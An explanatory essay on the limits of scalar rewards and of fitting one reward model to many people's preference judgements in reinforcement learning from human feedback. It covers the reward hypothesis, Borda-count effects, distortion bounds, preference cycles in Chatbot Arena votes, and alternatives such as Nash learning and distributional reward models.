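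The advantage of volunteered thumbs is also uncertain for chatbots. A robot's near miss is over in seconds, so a person asked about it later may have forgotten it or may be judging something else. A chatbot's written answer stays on the screen, so the timing of the question should matter less. People who choose to rate a chatbot may also be unusually pleased or annoyed, and Coroiu and colleagues' experiment can't show how well their thumbs represent everyone else's views.

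## Can one number express one person's goals?

A perfectly consistent teacher's feedback would have none of the noise or drift that Yu and colleagues measured, but the agent would still need it as one number per step. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed that reducing feedback to one number loses nothing. His *reward hypothesis* is that any goal or purpose can be well thought of as maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward.

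The hypothesis assumes that one number is enough, that averaging is the right way to handle chance, and that a person's view of a whole course of events can be split into rewards for its separate steps. A goal can conflict with one of these assumptions and fit the others, so a counterexample to the hypothesis does not necessarily show that one number is too few.

### What the person's preferences must be like

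Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, neither confirm nor refute the hypothesis. They work out which preferences a person must have for it to hold. The preferences are over *histories*, which are sequences of observations and actions, and over gambles between histories. Four of their conditions are the axioms of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern made famous in the 1940s:

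- *Completeness*: given any two gambles, the person prefers one or finds them equally good. Someone who cannot say whether a robot carer should put a patient's dignity before the patient's safety violates this. Having no answer is different from being indifferent, because an indifferent person would let any small bonus break the tie.
- *Transitivity*: a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A buyer who takes the cheaper of two cars when their quality is close, and the better one when it is not, can end up going in a circle. No scalar reward fits a circle, since the differences in score around it must add up to zero, as *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) points out.
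- *Independence*: a person who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to the same toss between a banana and chocolate. A parent with one treat and two children may violate this. The parent does not mind which child gets the treat, but would rather toss a coin than simply hand it to either.
- *Continuity*: if the person ranks the apple above the banana and the banana above the chocolate, some lottery between apple and chocolate is exactly as good as the banana. Someone who would accept no risk of injury, however small, for a faster delivery violates this.

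If a person meets all four conditions, we can assign each history h a number u(h) such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average u. This is enough to define a scalar reward, because the agent can receive the change in u after each step. The drawback is that this change may depend on everything that happened before the step.

Bowling and colleagues therefore add a fifth condition, which they call temporal γ-indifference. It ensures that the reward depends only on the latest observation and action, which makes it a *Markov* reward. For a step t followed by a history h, the condition gives

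u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

where the discount factor γ(t) may differ from step to step. Putting the same step in front of two histories may shrink the gap between them, but it must not reverse their order. The owner of a house plant can easily violate this. At first the owner prefers that the robot water the plant. Once it has done so, the owner prefers that it stop, so the same first step has reversed the order of "water" and "do nothing". (If the robot could sense damp soil, the two waterings would count as different steps and the problem would disappear.)

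A plain sum of rewards, without discounting, requires an even stronger condition, which Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) call additivity in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*. Under additivity, adding the same first step to two sequences doesn't change the difference in value between them.

Psychologists have found that people often violate the classical axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that how people pursue a goal is separate from what the goal is. That is a fair defence of the theorem, but it assumes that people's goals, carefully stated, would satisfy the axioms. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) emphasises a consequence of this assumption, that a reward function cannot encode goals with incomparable or incommensurable parts.

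### The same way up on both shelves

A goal can be clear and still have no Markov reward that expresses it. Suppose a robot puts glasses away on two shelves, visiting left and right in turn. On each visit it stands the glasses upright or upside down. Either way is fine with the owner, as long as both shelves match. The robot's state is the shelf in front of it, so it has four deterministic policies: (up, up), (down, down), (up, down) and (down, up). The owner wants a reward that makes only the first two optimal.

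Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, prove that there is none. (Their version asks for a different action in each state, which becomes the same problem if one swaps the names of the actions in one state.) For the shelves, the proof takes a few lines. What the robot does never affects which shelf comes next, so the value of a policy is a fixed multiple of its reward at the left shelf plus a fixed multiple of its reward at the right shelf. Therefore

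V(up, up) + V(down, down) = V(up, down) + V(down, up)

because both sides contain the same four terms. If the two matching policies both reach the highest possible value M, the left side is 2M. Neither mismatched policy can exceed M, so each must equal M, and all four policies are optimal.

Relaxing the standard to require only that both matching policies beat both mismatched ones does not help, because the left side of the equation would then be larger than the right. The relaxed standard does help with some other goals. If the owner wants at least one shelf upright, three policies are acceptable, and no reward makes exactly those three optimal. But a reward of 1 for "up" and 0 for "down" ranks all three above the fourth.

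Abel and colleagues also tested how often no suitable reward exists. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies in tiny environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and this became more common as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or establishes that none exists, but it requires a full description of the environment. Even if a goal has a suitable reward in each of two environments, there may be no single reward that works in both.

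Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that any single deterministic policy can be expressed by a reward that gives +1 for the action the policy would take and −1 for every other action. However, a designer who can write that reward already knows the right action in every state, so the agent has little left to work out. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, add that agents in complex environments rarely find the optimal policy. A useful reward must therefore also rank the imperfect policies that training is likely to produce.

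### Memory as a repair

The shelf problem is solved if the robot remembers which way up it placed the previous glasses. The state is now the shelf plus that memory, and the reward is +1 for a match, −1 for a mismatch and 0 for the first placement. The robot can start either way and earns the most reward by placing the remaining glasses the same way, which is what the owner wanted. In Bowling and colleagues' terms, the original goal broke only the fifth condition, because the first placement reversed the owner's preference about the second.

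Adding one remembered fact to the state is manageable, but adding the full history creates too many states. The button-pressing arm has five actions, so there are 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, possible sequences of ten actions, not counting the gripper's positions. An agent that treats each history as a new state will almost never see the same state twice. The designer can avoid this by storing only the relevant facts, but has to know which ones they are. This is hardest when the designer chose human feedback because the goal was difficult to write down.

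A human teacher already remembers what happened earlier. Bowling and colleagues extend their theorem to a designer who observes more than the agent does, and whose reward can depend on those extra observations, but the agent's difficulty remains. If the owner gives a thumbs up for "upright" at the right shelf on Monday and a thumbs down for it on Tuesday, both may be correct, given what was on the left shelf. To a robot that sees only the right shelf, the feedback looks inconsistent, and the two signals cancel out. Some of what an algorithm treats as noise may be history that its state leaves out.

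This is less of a problem for language models, because the prompt includes any earlier turns of the conversation and the reward is for a complete answer. A rule such as "use the same spelling throughout" depends on history for an agent that acts one word at a time, but a reward for the whole answer can express it directly.

### Is a scalar reward enough?

In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton went beyond the reward hypothesis by proposing that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. They answered the worry that agents have several objectives by arguing that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of them, as well as attitudes to risk. They regarded methods designed for several objectives as solutions to special cases.

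Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argue in *Scalar reward is not enough* that an agent that can handle any number of rewards is more general than one that can handle only a single reward. Their main technical objection is that weighted combinations of rewards cannot reach every sensible compromise between goals.

Suppose a kitchen robot can make three dinners, scored for health and enjoyment: salad (1, 0), cake (0, 1) and stew (0.4, 0.4). With a weight w between 0 and 1 on health and 1 − w on enjoyment, the salad scores w, the cake 1 − w and the stew 0.4. The larger of w and 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so the stew never scores highest. But a diner who wants some health and some enjoyment might well choose it.

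If the reward is instead the smaller of the two scores, the salad and the cake get 0 and the stew gets 0.4. This reward is still one number, so the example shows a limit of linear weighting rather than of scalar rewards.

The reply is more complicated when the robot cooks ten dinners. Alternating salad and cake gives a total of 5 for health and 5 for enjoyment, while ten stews give 4 for each. If the reward for each dinner is the smaller of its two scores, alternating earns a total reward of 0 and the stews earn 4. This reward suits a diner who wants balance at every meal, but not one who wants it over the ten days. For the second diner, the reward should depend on the smaller of the two totals, so the robot must track both.

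If the robot instead tosses a coin once and serves either ten salads or ten cakes, the expected totals are again 5 and 5, although the diner actually gets 10 of one and none of the other. Someone who judges by the smaller *expected* total will rank this gamble above ten stews, and ten stews above either ten salads or ten cakes. No reward can produce this ranking, however much memory is added, because a gamble's average score cannot be higher than the score of its best outcome, and both outcomes here score less than the stews. The parent with one treat violates independence in the same way. A manufacturer with thousands of robots might reasonably judge by expected totals, because the averages describe what is actually served across thousands of kitchens, though this seems strange for a single kitchen.

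Suppose a goal ranks policies by their expected returns under several rewards. Skalse and Abate prove that if any single Markov reward on the original states reproduces that ranking, then a weighted sum of those rewards does too. Therefore, no single Markov reward on those states can rank policies by their worst objective, or by how many thresholds they reach, except in degenerate cases.

Vamplew and colleagues also appeal to biology. Animals have separate drives such as hunger and thirst, and the value of food relative to water changes with the animal's condition. This is weaker evidence, because a fixed function can merge many drives into one number, and the state can absorb weights that change with context. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) concedes both points, although it is otherwise critical of the reward hypothesis. It argues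 that the difficulty lies in the form of a drive, and treats instrumental goals as minimum criteria that an organism has to meet. This rules out a single number only for some criteria, namely those for averages or probabilities. If every history either meets the criterion or fails it, a score of 1 or 0 is enough.

Other arguments by Vamplew and colleagues hold even when a scalar can express the goal. An agent that learns about health and enjoyment separately can adapt quickly when the diner's priorities change, whereas one that has only received the combined score has to learn again. Learning them separately also lets the designer see which trade-off led to a bad dinner.

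### Caution

Many people would take a sure 5 points over an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Skalse and Abate use this example to introduce risk aversion. A single number can represent this preference if each extra point adds less value than the one before. If value is the square root of points, for example, the sure 5 is worth 2.24 and the gamble averages 1.66.

The difficulty again arises because rewards add up over time. If the agent has already collected 100 points, the sure option leads to √105, or 10.25, while the gamble averages √111 and √100, or 10.27. The same person now prefers the gamble. The right action depends on the points collected so far, so a reward based only on the current state and action cannot capture this preference. Skalse and Abate prove that, with a fixed discount factor, a Markov reward cannot reproduce any curved increasing function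 of the return. Silver and colleagues were right that a scalar can represent caution, but in general the agent's state must include a running total of its rewards.

There is an exception if the discount factor can vary, as Bowling and colleagues allow. Suppose the person values a total of G points at 1 − exp(−αG), where α sets the degree of caution. Past winnings then don't affect how the person judges a gamble. Discounting the future by exp(−αr) after a step that earns r points satisfies the fifth condition, provided that r is never negative.

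Designers also try to make agents cautious by subtracting a penalty for variance. In Bowling and colleagues' example, the agent receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses to add 0 or 1. With a large enough penalty, it picks the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. An ordinary reward can make this behaviour optimal if the agent remembers the first number. But an ordinary reward can't reproduce how the penalty ranks gambles in general, because that ranking breaks the independence axiom. With a penalty of 2 per unit of variance, an even chance of 2 points scores 1 − 2 = −1, while an even chance of 1 point scores 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the penalty favours the smaller prize. Here it seems more sensible to keep the axiom and give up the penalty.

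### Limits and absolute rules

Designers often want an agent to do one thing well while keeping something else within a limit. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, uses a two-state example to show why a single reward may not achieve this. In a version with the same numbers and an added story, a delivery robot starts behind a busy yard on three days in four. Crossing the yard earns +1 for speed and −1 for safety, and waiting earns 0 for both. On the other days, the robot starts on the far side and earns +1 for both. The owner wants the highest average speed score that keeps the average safety score at or above 0.

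If the robot always crosses, speed averages 1 but safety averages −0.5, which breaks the limit. If it always waits, both average 0.25. The best policy is to cross on a random third of the days when it starts behind the yard, so that speed averages 0.5 and safety averages exactly 0.

The natural way to merge the two scores is speed + λ × safety. Crossing is then worth 1 − λ and waiting is worth 0. With λ below 1 the robot always crosses, and with λ above 1 it always waits. At λ = 1 every policy is equally good, so the reward gives the robot no reason to cross only a third of the time. As with the coin toss for dinners, the owner prefers a mixture of two options to either one alone, and no expected score can represent that preference.

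An owner may not want a robot that makes some choices at random. Szepesvári notes that randomised decisions are hard to explain and to account for. But deterministic policies can do much worse, and checking whether any of them meets the limits is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. A limit on each run is easier to enforce. If the rule is at most ten crossings a month, the robot can count them, and a heavy penalty for the eleventh will keep it within the limit.

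No finite penalty can express the rule "never risk an injury to save time". If an injury loses a million points and a saved minute earns one, a robot will accept any injury risk below one in a million to save a minute. A larger penalty only lowers that threshold. Someone who rejects every such trade violates the continuity axiom of expected utility theory and needs a ranked list of objectives, in which speed matters only when choosing between equally safe policies. Few people apply such a rule consistently, since it would forbid driving to the shops, so a large finite penalty may be closer to what they want.

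Developers of language models already use alternatives to the weighted sum. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) reports that penalty methods often enforce limits weakly or oscillate. Agnihotri's method for language models maximises one objective, such as helpfulness, while keeping the others above adjustable thresholds. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026), a rubric scores each answer on many criteria, and training switches between groups of criteria instead of adding them all up, partly because the combined score varies less from answer to answer. For example, an accurate but rude answer and a polite but wrong one may both average 0.5, so training has no basis for favouring either. This learning problem can arise even when the weighted sum expresses the developer's goal perfectly.

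### Which failures belong to scalars?

| Goal | What fails | What would work |
|---|---|---|
| Glasses the same way up on both shelves | Memoryless reward | Remembering the last placement |
| Caution that depends on points so far | Memoryless reward | A running total in the state |
| The balanced dinner | Linear weighting | A non-linear score |
| Balance between expected totals, or a limit on an average | Averaging one score over chance | Separate objectives or constraints |
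| No trade between safety and speed at any odds | Any single number | A ranked list of objectives |
| Options that the person cannot compare | Any single number | A partial ranking |

Only the last two rows are objections to using scalars at all. For the limits on averages, one could still give each policy a single number, such as the smaller of its two expected totals, but that number is not the expected value of any reward. Incomparable options may also be less of a problem than they seem, because a complete ranking can respect every comparison the person can make. However, such a ranking hides the person's hesitation, which could have given the agent a reason to stop and ask.

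The first two rows concern how designers usually write rewards. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) similarly treats Abel and colleagues' theorem as a limit on one notation for goals. Christiano and colleagues' reward model uses that notation when it adds up a score for each observation and action in a clip. If the person comparing clips cares whether the shelves match, but no single observation shows both shelves, more comparisons will not train the model to reward matching shelves.

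## What is lost when one reward is fitted to many judgements?

One number may be able to express each teacher's goals, but developers usually fit a single reward model to the pooled choices of many teachers. That model has to give one score to an answer that some people love and others dislike, and to an answer with a serious flaw that most people missed. It also has to give one score to each answer in a cycle, where the pooled choices favour A over B, B over C and C over A.

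### Sixty people against forty

Suppose 100 people compare answers A and B, and we know how much each person values each answer on a common scale from 0 to 1. Sixty people value A at 0.6 and B at 0.5. The other forty value A at 0 and B at 0.9. On average, A is worth 0.36 and B 0.66. If everyone always picks the answer they value more, A wins 60 per cent of the comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model then scores A 0.41 above B, and training pushes the agent towards the answer with the lower average value.

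The votes record which answer each person preferred but not by how much. Less consistent voters would help, because they would sometimes vote against a weak preference, and the vote shares would then reflect how weak it is. Suppose each person follows the Bradley-Terry formula with their own values multiplied by k, where a larger k describes a more consistent person. At k = 5, the sixty choose A only 62 per cent of the time, while the forty almost never do, so A gets 38 per cent of the votes and the fit correctly favours B. At k = 20, the sixty choose A 88 per cent of the time, so A gets 53 per cent of the votes and the fit favours A instead.

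Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat this as a case of *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the reward model. Examples include the voter's identity, a passing mood, and instructions that ask some annotators to judge helpfulness and others to judge harm.

They prove that if all pairs appear equally often, the fitted scores rank answers by their *Borda count*, which is an answer's average chance of beating the others. This is because the best Bradley-Terry scores make each answer's predicted number of wins equal its actual number, so an answer that wins more often needs a higher score. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that DPO also ranks answers by Borda count.

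The Borda count is an old voting rule with known weaknesses. Suppose sixty people rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and forty rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C with 60 per cent of the vote, so its Borda count is 0.6. B gets 40 per cent against A but 100 per cent against C, which gives it 0.7 and first place. Without C, A would have come first.

Voters can exploit this. If the sixty pretend to prefer C to B, B gets only 40 per cent against each rival, its count falls to 0.4, and A wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators who want to influence a model therefore have a reason to misreport their preferences.

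Their main example is a hypothetical chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The fitted reward therefore favours leaving it out. This spares most users a small annoyance but deprives a minority of information they need to afford college.

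The fit ranks answers by average value when people's values vary randomly around the average in the same way for every answer. Ordinary carelessness may come close to meeting this condition, but the Pell Grant advice does not, because it divides users far more than most answers do. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no deterministic algorithm can always recover the ranking by average value from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. The fit can get that ranking wrong even when, for every pair of answers, most people prefer the one with the higher average.

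Targets other than average value are also defensible. Borda count gives less weight to extreme feelings, which hurts the low-income students but could be a safeguard in other cases, because a system that favoured whoever felt most strongly might be dangerous.

### How far the average can fall short

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage as a ratio, which they call *distortion*. They divide the average value of the best possible policy by the average value of the policy that a method learns, and take the worst case over all populations. Each person's values lie between 0 and 1, and each person chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula with the same k. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

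(k / 2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

when there are many possible answers. This is 1.08 at k = 1, about 2.5 at k = 5 and about 5 at k = 10.

The proof uses a population whose votes give no information about which answer is best. Suppose k is 10, and 9 per cent of people value answer S at 1 and every other answer at 0. Everyone else values S at 0 and every other answer at 0.02. The first group nearly always chooses S, while the rest lean against it only slightly, so S wins almost exactly half of its comparisons. All the other pairs also split evenly. On average S is worth about five times as much as any other answer, but a method that uses only these votes can do no better than guess which answer is S.

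RLHF's worst-case distortion exceeds this limit. If nothing keeps the policy near its starting point, the distortion grows at least twice as fast as the limit for large k, and is at most the limit squared, which is 25 at k = 10. If a constraint on the KL divergence keeps the policy close, the worst-case distortion grows exponentially with k.

For example, suppose k is again 10 and two people in 10,000 value Y at 1 and X and Z at 0. Everyone else values Z at 1, X at 0.1 and Y at 0. X and Y nearly always lose to Z, but Y beats Z about 2.5 times in 10,000 and X beats Z about 2.2 times, because the few people who value Y choose it every time. If Z appears so often that X and Y are hardly ever compared with each other, Y gets a higher score than X. This does no harm if the policy can learn to answer Z. But if the starting policy almost never produces Z and training has to stay close to that policy,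 the choice is between X and Y. RLHF then picks Y, although X is worth 500 times as much on average.

These are worst cases, and nobody has shown that real populations come near them. The exponential result also depends on a mismatch between the answers people compared and the answers the policy can give, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be without that mismatch. They note that the problem extends to Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by users' votes, so its top-ranked model may not be the most useful on average.

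### Votes that run in a circle

If most people prefer A to B, most prefer B to C and most prefer C to A, no set of scores can reproduce those preferences, because A would have to score higher than itself. The same is true when one person's preferences are circular.

A group's majority preferences can form a cycle even when every member ranks the answers consistently. Suppose a third of people rank three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. A then beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. The Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split for every pair. It therefore loses all the information in the votes, which is about 0.08 bits per comparison.

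Votes can be incompatible with scores even when the majorities don't form a circle. In the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two scores is the log odds of preferring one option to the other, so the log odds around any loop, from A to B to C and back to A, must add up to zero. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, uses this as a test, because exact scores exist if and only if the sum is zero around every loop. The earlier votes on the robot arm's three attempts fail the test. Two-thirds preferred A to B, two-thirds preferred B to C and two-thirds preferred A to C, so the sum around the loop is 0.69 + 0.69 − 0.69 = 0.69.

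Data can pass the test because of how a developer built them. Pukdee and colleagues prove that one score always fits exactly if the preferred and rejected answers to each prompt come from two independent sources, such as a "good" generator and a "bad" one. The exact fit then reflects the design of the pairs and need not be evidence of people's preferences.

### Differences that people overlook

A vote can be close because two answers are almost equally good. It can also be close because one of them is fluent, confident and subtly wrong, and most people did not notice. Xing models both cases with one equation:

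log odds of choosing A over B = attention × [R(A) − R(B)] + default

R is the value a person would assign after considering everything relevant. Attention is zero or more and can differ from pair to pair. The default covers influences unrelated to R, such as the order of the answers or a familiar format.

If attention is the same for every pair and there is no default, the fitted scores are the true values multiplied by a constant. This can fail when some differences are easier to see than others. In Xing's example, the true values are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. The log odds are ε for A over B, ε for A over C and 5ε for B over C, where ε is a small positive number. The majority is right on all three pairs, but scores can fit exactly only if the log odds for A over B and B over C add up to the log odds for A over C. Here they add up to 6ε instead of ε, so no scores fit exactly.

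We can find the best fit by hand. For small log odds, the probability of a choice is close to ½ plus a quarter of the log odds. Set C's score to 0 and call the other two a and b. Each answer's predicted wins must equal its actual wins, and after cancelling the halves and quarters this gives one equation for A and one for B:

(a − b) + a = ε + ε

(b − a) + b = −ε + 5ε

These simplify to 2a − b = 2ε and 2b − a = 4ε, so a is 8ε/3 and b is 10ε/3. The fit ranks B above A, although A is the best answer and beats B whenever people compare them. With ε = 0.1, the numbers are:

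| Pair | True difference | Attention | Vote for the better answer | Prediction of the fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.10 | 52.5% | 48.3% |
| A over C | 2 | 0.05 | 52.5% | 56.6% |
| B over C | 1 | 0.50 | 62.2% | 58.3% |

This is another effect of the Borda count. B wins 54.9 per cent of its comparisons on average because its advantage over C is easy to see, while A wins only 52.5 per cent.

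Collecting more votes makes the three percentages more precise but doesn't show what produced them. A vote of 52.5 per cent fits a true difference of 0.1 with attention 1 as well as it fits a true difference of 1 with attention 0.1. Both combinations predict the same votes, so more votes would only give a more precise estimate of the product of difference and attention. Xing proves that if an unknown default may also affect the votes, any values are compatible with them. Without defaults, the votes show which answer in each pair is better, but not by how much.

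A designer needs many more votes when attention is low, even if the designer knows how low it is. Suppose the true difference is 1 in one direction or the other, and the designer wants to find the right direction with at most a 5 per cent chance of error. By Xing's lower bound, this takes at least four votes with attention 1 and at least 324 with attention 0.1. With attention 0, no number of votes is enough.

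The loop test also misses consistent biases. If people always tend to prefer concise or familiar-looking answers, that preference adds a fixed amount to each answer's score. The loops still add up to zero, and the reward model learns the preference as if it were quality.

### Cycles in the Chatbot Arena votes

Xing applied the loop test to 57,477 contests between 64 language models on Chatbot Arena. Xing dropped ties, which made up 31 per cent of the contests, and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes. This left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs among 32 models. Xing split the squared log odds into a part that scores can reproduce and a cyclic part that they cannot.

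The cyclic share was 4.2 per cent. Chance alone produces some cycles, so Xing generated 2,000 artificial sets of votes from the best-fitting scores. The cyclic share averaged 2.5 per cent across these sets and reached 4.2 per cent in only 0.8 per cent of them. Even the best-fitting single score per model lost 0.0034 bits per comparison, or about 0.0013 after a correction for noise.

A single score per model therefore predicts how one model will do against another across all users and prompts with very little loss. The loss for the three-way circle above is more than twenty times as large. But the loss in bits can be small simply because close votes contain little information. Xing's three-answer example loses only about 0.005 bits per comparison at ε = 0.1, and it still reverses the top two answers. Its cyclic share is 31 per cent, much larger than in the Arena data, so the Arena figures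 don't imply a similar reversal, though they don't rule one out among models with nearly equal scores.

We can learn even less from these figures about the rewards that developers use for training. The analysis compares whole models, whereas a training reward scores single answers, and cycles among answers to particular prompts could cancel out in the averages. Cycles also do not measure the harm from disagreement. The split of sixty people to forty over two answers produced no cycle, because a cycle needs at least three items.

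Xing is cautious about the cause of the cycles because the votes combine many people and prompts, and such pooling can create cycles even when every voter pays attention. The analysis covers only the pairs that the platform chose to show often. Coding prompts had the largest excess of cycles, which fits the idea that code is hard to judge, but the data for separate subjects were too sparse for a firm conclusion. When Xing counted ties as half a win for each side, the overall result weakened to borderline significance. Although the votes are strong evidence against an exact score for each model, they are weak evidence about whether voters were paying attention.

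### What a fifty-fifty vote can mean

A developer who sees an even vote has to decide whether to average it out, serve different people differently or ask more questions. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous votes cannot settle this, because very different populations produce the same result. Three extreme cases show what would distinguish them:

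| Population | Vote for A | Same person gives the same answer twice | Would decline to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks a side at random each time | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half firmly prefer A and half firmly prefer B | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference, but the program demands one | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Asking the same person twice measures lasting disagreement, and an option to abstain measures how many people have no preference. Suppose two different people disagree about a pair 45 per cent of the time, while one person contradicts an earlier answer 15 per cent of the time. In Saravanan and colleagues' model, lasting disagreement is twice the difference between these rates, or 0.6 on a scale where 1 means two equal groups with fixed, opposite preferences.

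Both measures take little effort to collect, since a developer needs them only for a sample of questions. The evidence for them comes from artificial data that match the theory. The theory assumes that a person's second judgement does not depend on the first, so someone who remembers their first judgement and repeats it will look more certain than they are. A developer also can't tell from an abstention whether the person found the answers equal, incomparable or too tiring to read.

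Rankings of three or more answers can reveal differences that anonymous pairwise comparisons miss, because each ranking links several judgements by one person. Suppose half of one group ranks the answers A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, while in a second group all six orders are equally common. Every pair splits evenly in both groups. But nobody in the first group puts B first, and a third of the second group does, so one ranking from each person reveals the difference. Raheja and Pochhi report a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot identify hidden types of annotator and that rankings of at least three answers are necessary.

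The usual model for rankings, Plackett-Luce, assumes that people pick the best answer first, then the best of the rest. The probability of each pick is proportional to the exponential of the answer's score. With the earlier scores of 1.39, 0.69 and 0, the exponentials are 4, 2 and 1, so the order A, B, C has a probability of 4/7 × 2/3, or 38 per cent. Fitting one set of scores to everybody's rankings would pool people again. To benefit from rankings, a developer has to fit separate scores for several types of people, and annotators have to read and order more text for each question.

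Adding more teachers solves only part of the problem. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, treat teachers as imperfect versions of one ideal judge. Over K episodes with M teachers, their algorithm's total shortfall grows roughly as √(K/M) + ω, where ω caps the total amount by which each teacher's choice probabilities may depart from the ideal judge's. With 10,000 episodes, going from one teacher to 100 reduces the first term from 100 to 10 but leaves ω unchanged. They also prove that no algorithm can avoid a shortfall of order ω in the worst case. Because the model assumes a single right answer, it suits teachers who differ in expertise but not people who want different things.

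### Learning preferences instead of scores

The most direct remedy for cycles is to stop fitting scores. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) train a *preference model*, which takes two answers and predicts how likely a random person is to prefer the first. This model can represent cycles. Because there may be no best answer, they look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In game theory this is a Nash equilibrium, and it may choose at random among several answers.

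Munos and colleagues give an example in which 30 per cent of people prefer answer Q to P, 35 per cent prefer P to R, and 35 per cent prefer R to Q, with each group indifferent about the other pairs. Together, these preferences form a cycle, but a reward model gives P a slightly higher score, and a policy that maximises only this score always answers P. If the first group grows to 36 per cent and the others shrink to 32 per cent each, the policy switches completely to Q. The Nash policy gives P, Q and R with probabilities of 35, 35 and 30 per cent before the change, and 32, 32 and 36 per cent after it.

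Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves the lowest possible worst-case distortion with one comparison per person, with or without a limit on how far the policy moves. This is a strong reason to prefer Nash learning to a fitted reward, but Nash learning does not recover how strongly people feel. If A and B are the only options, and sixty people firmly prefer A while forty firmly prefer B, the Nash policy still answers A every time.

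Using a preference model also has practical drawbacks. The policy has to be trained against another policy, which in one version of the method is a mixture of the current policy and the original one. Two users who ask the same question may get different answers by chance. A preference model can't score a single answer on its own, so a developer who wants to rate one has to compare it with something else.

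Xing adds that a preference model learns what people chose, not what they would have chosen after careful thought. If most people overlook a flaw, the model predicts this, and the Nash policy is not penalised for the flaw.

### Distributions and several rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues keep the scores but replace each single score with a range. In one version of their method, the model gives each answer a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and predicts

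P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large σ marks an answer on which hidden context matters. It doesn't mean that the model has seen too little data, so it need not shrink as the votes accumulate.

The test of this idea used a public set of comparisons in which some annotators had judged which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful. The data given to the reward models did not include which instruction applied. The measure was how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. A standard model trained only on the helpfulness judgements did so for 52.4 per cent of the prompts, compared with 3.7 per cent for one trained only on the harmlessness judgements and 25.1 per cent for one trained on both.

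A version that gives probabilities to a list of possible scores did worse, at 32.1 per cent, when it ranked answers by the mean of each distribution. Ranking them by the low end instead reduced the figure to 13.4 per cent. Accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2 per cent, compared with 68.2 for the standard model. The method also detected that something was missing, because the answers explained much less of the variation in the combined data than in either part.

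Pessimism works here because the two sets of judgements disagree about a harmful answer that looks helpful. People also disagree about the Pell Grant advice, but pessimism would probably not help in that case. The advice's pessimistic score would reflect the users who found it a nuisance, and the few who needed it would count for even less than before.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) similarly predicts a probability for each rating on a fixed scale, so the distribution can have two peaks when annotators disagree. It improved accuracy on reward-model benchmarks by 2.9 to 7.4 per cent over earlier models. Those benchmarks test whether a model picks the preferred answer, so the gain doesn't show that the peaks match real groups of people.

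If the hidden context is a known criterion, a reward model can have several outputs, or *heads*, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. This keeps the two criteria separate without having to guess at distributions. But it requires a record of which criterion each annotator used, which is often missing, especially when people read the same instructions differently. The developer must also decide how to combine the outputs, which raises the same difficulties as any weighted sum. Separate heads also don't resolve disagreements about what is helpful.

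### Different rewards for different people

A system that can identify its user could in principle use a separate reward model for each person instead of finding one answer for everybody. Gölz and colleagues note that enough comparisons of the same answers by one person would reveal that person's values up to a constant. Few users will supply that many, so most methods share data among similar people.

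*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes mixture methods for people whose types are unknown. These methods start with a rough guess at several types, estimate the probability that each person belongs to each type, train a policy for each type on the choices weighted by those probabilities, and repeat. The developer has to choose the number of types and needs several linked answers from each person. The system must initially guess the type of a new user who has given no feedback.

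The task is easier if the groups are known. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train one policy that takes a user's group memberships as an input and needs only one comparison from each user. The main difficulty is that groups may overlap, and a person who belongs to several still gets only one answer. Training a separate policy for every combination of ten groups could require up to 1,024 policies. The amount of data needed to train the single policy grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, though the total sample must be larger when groups are small.

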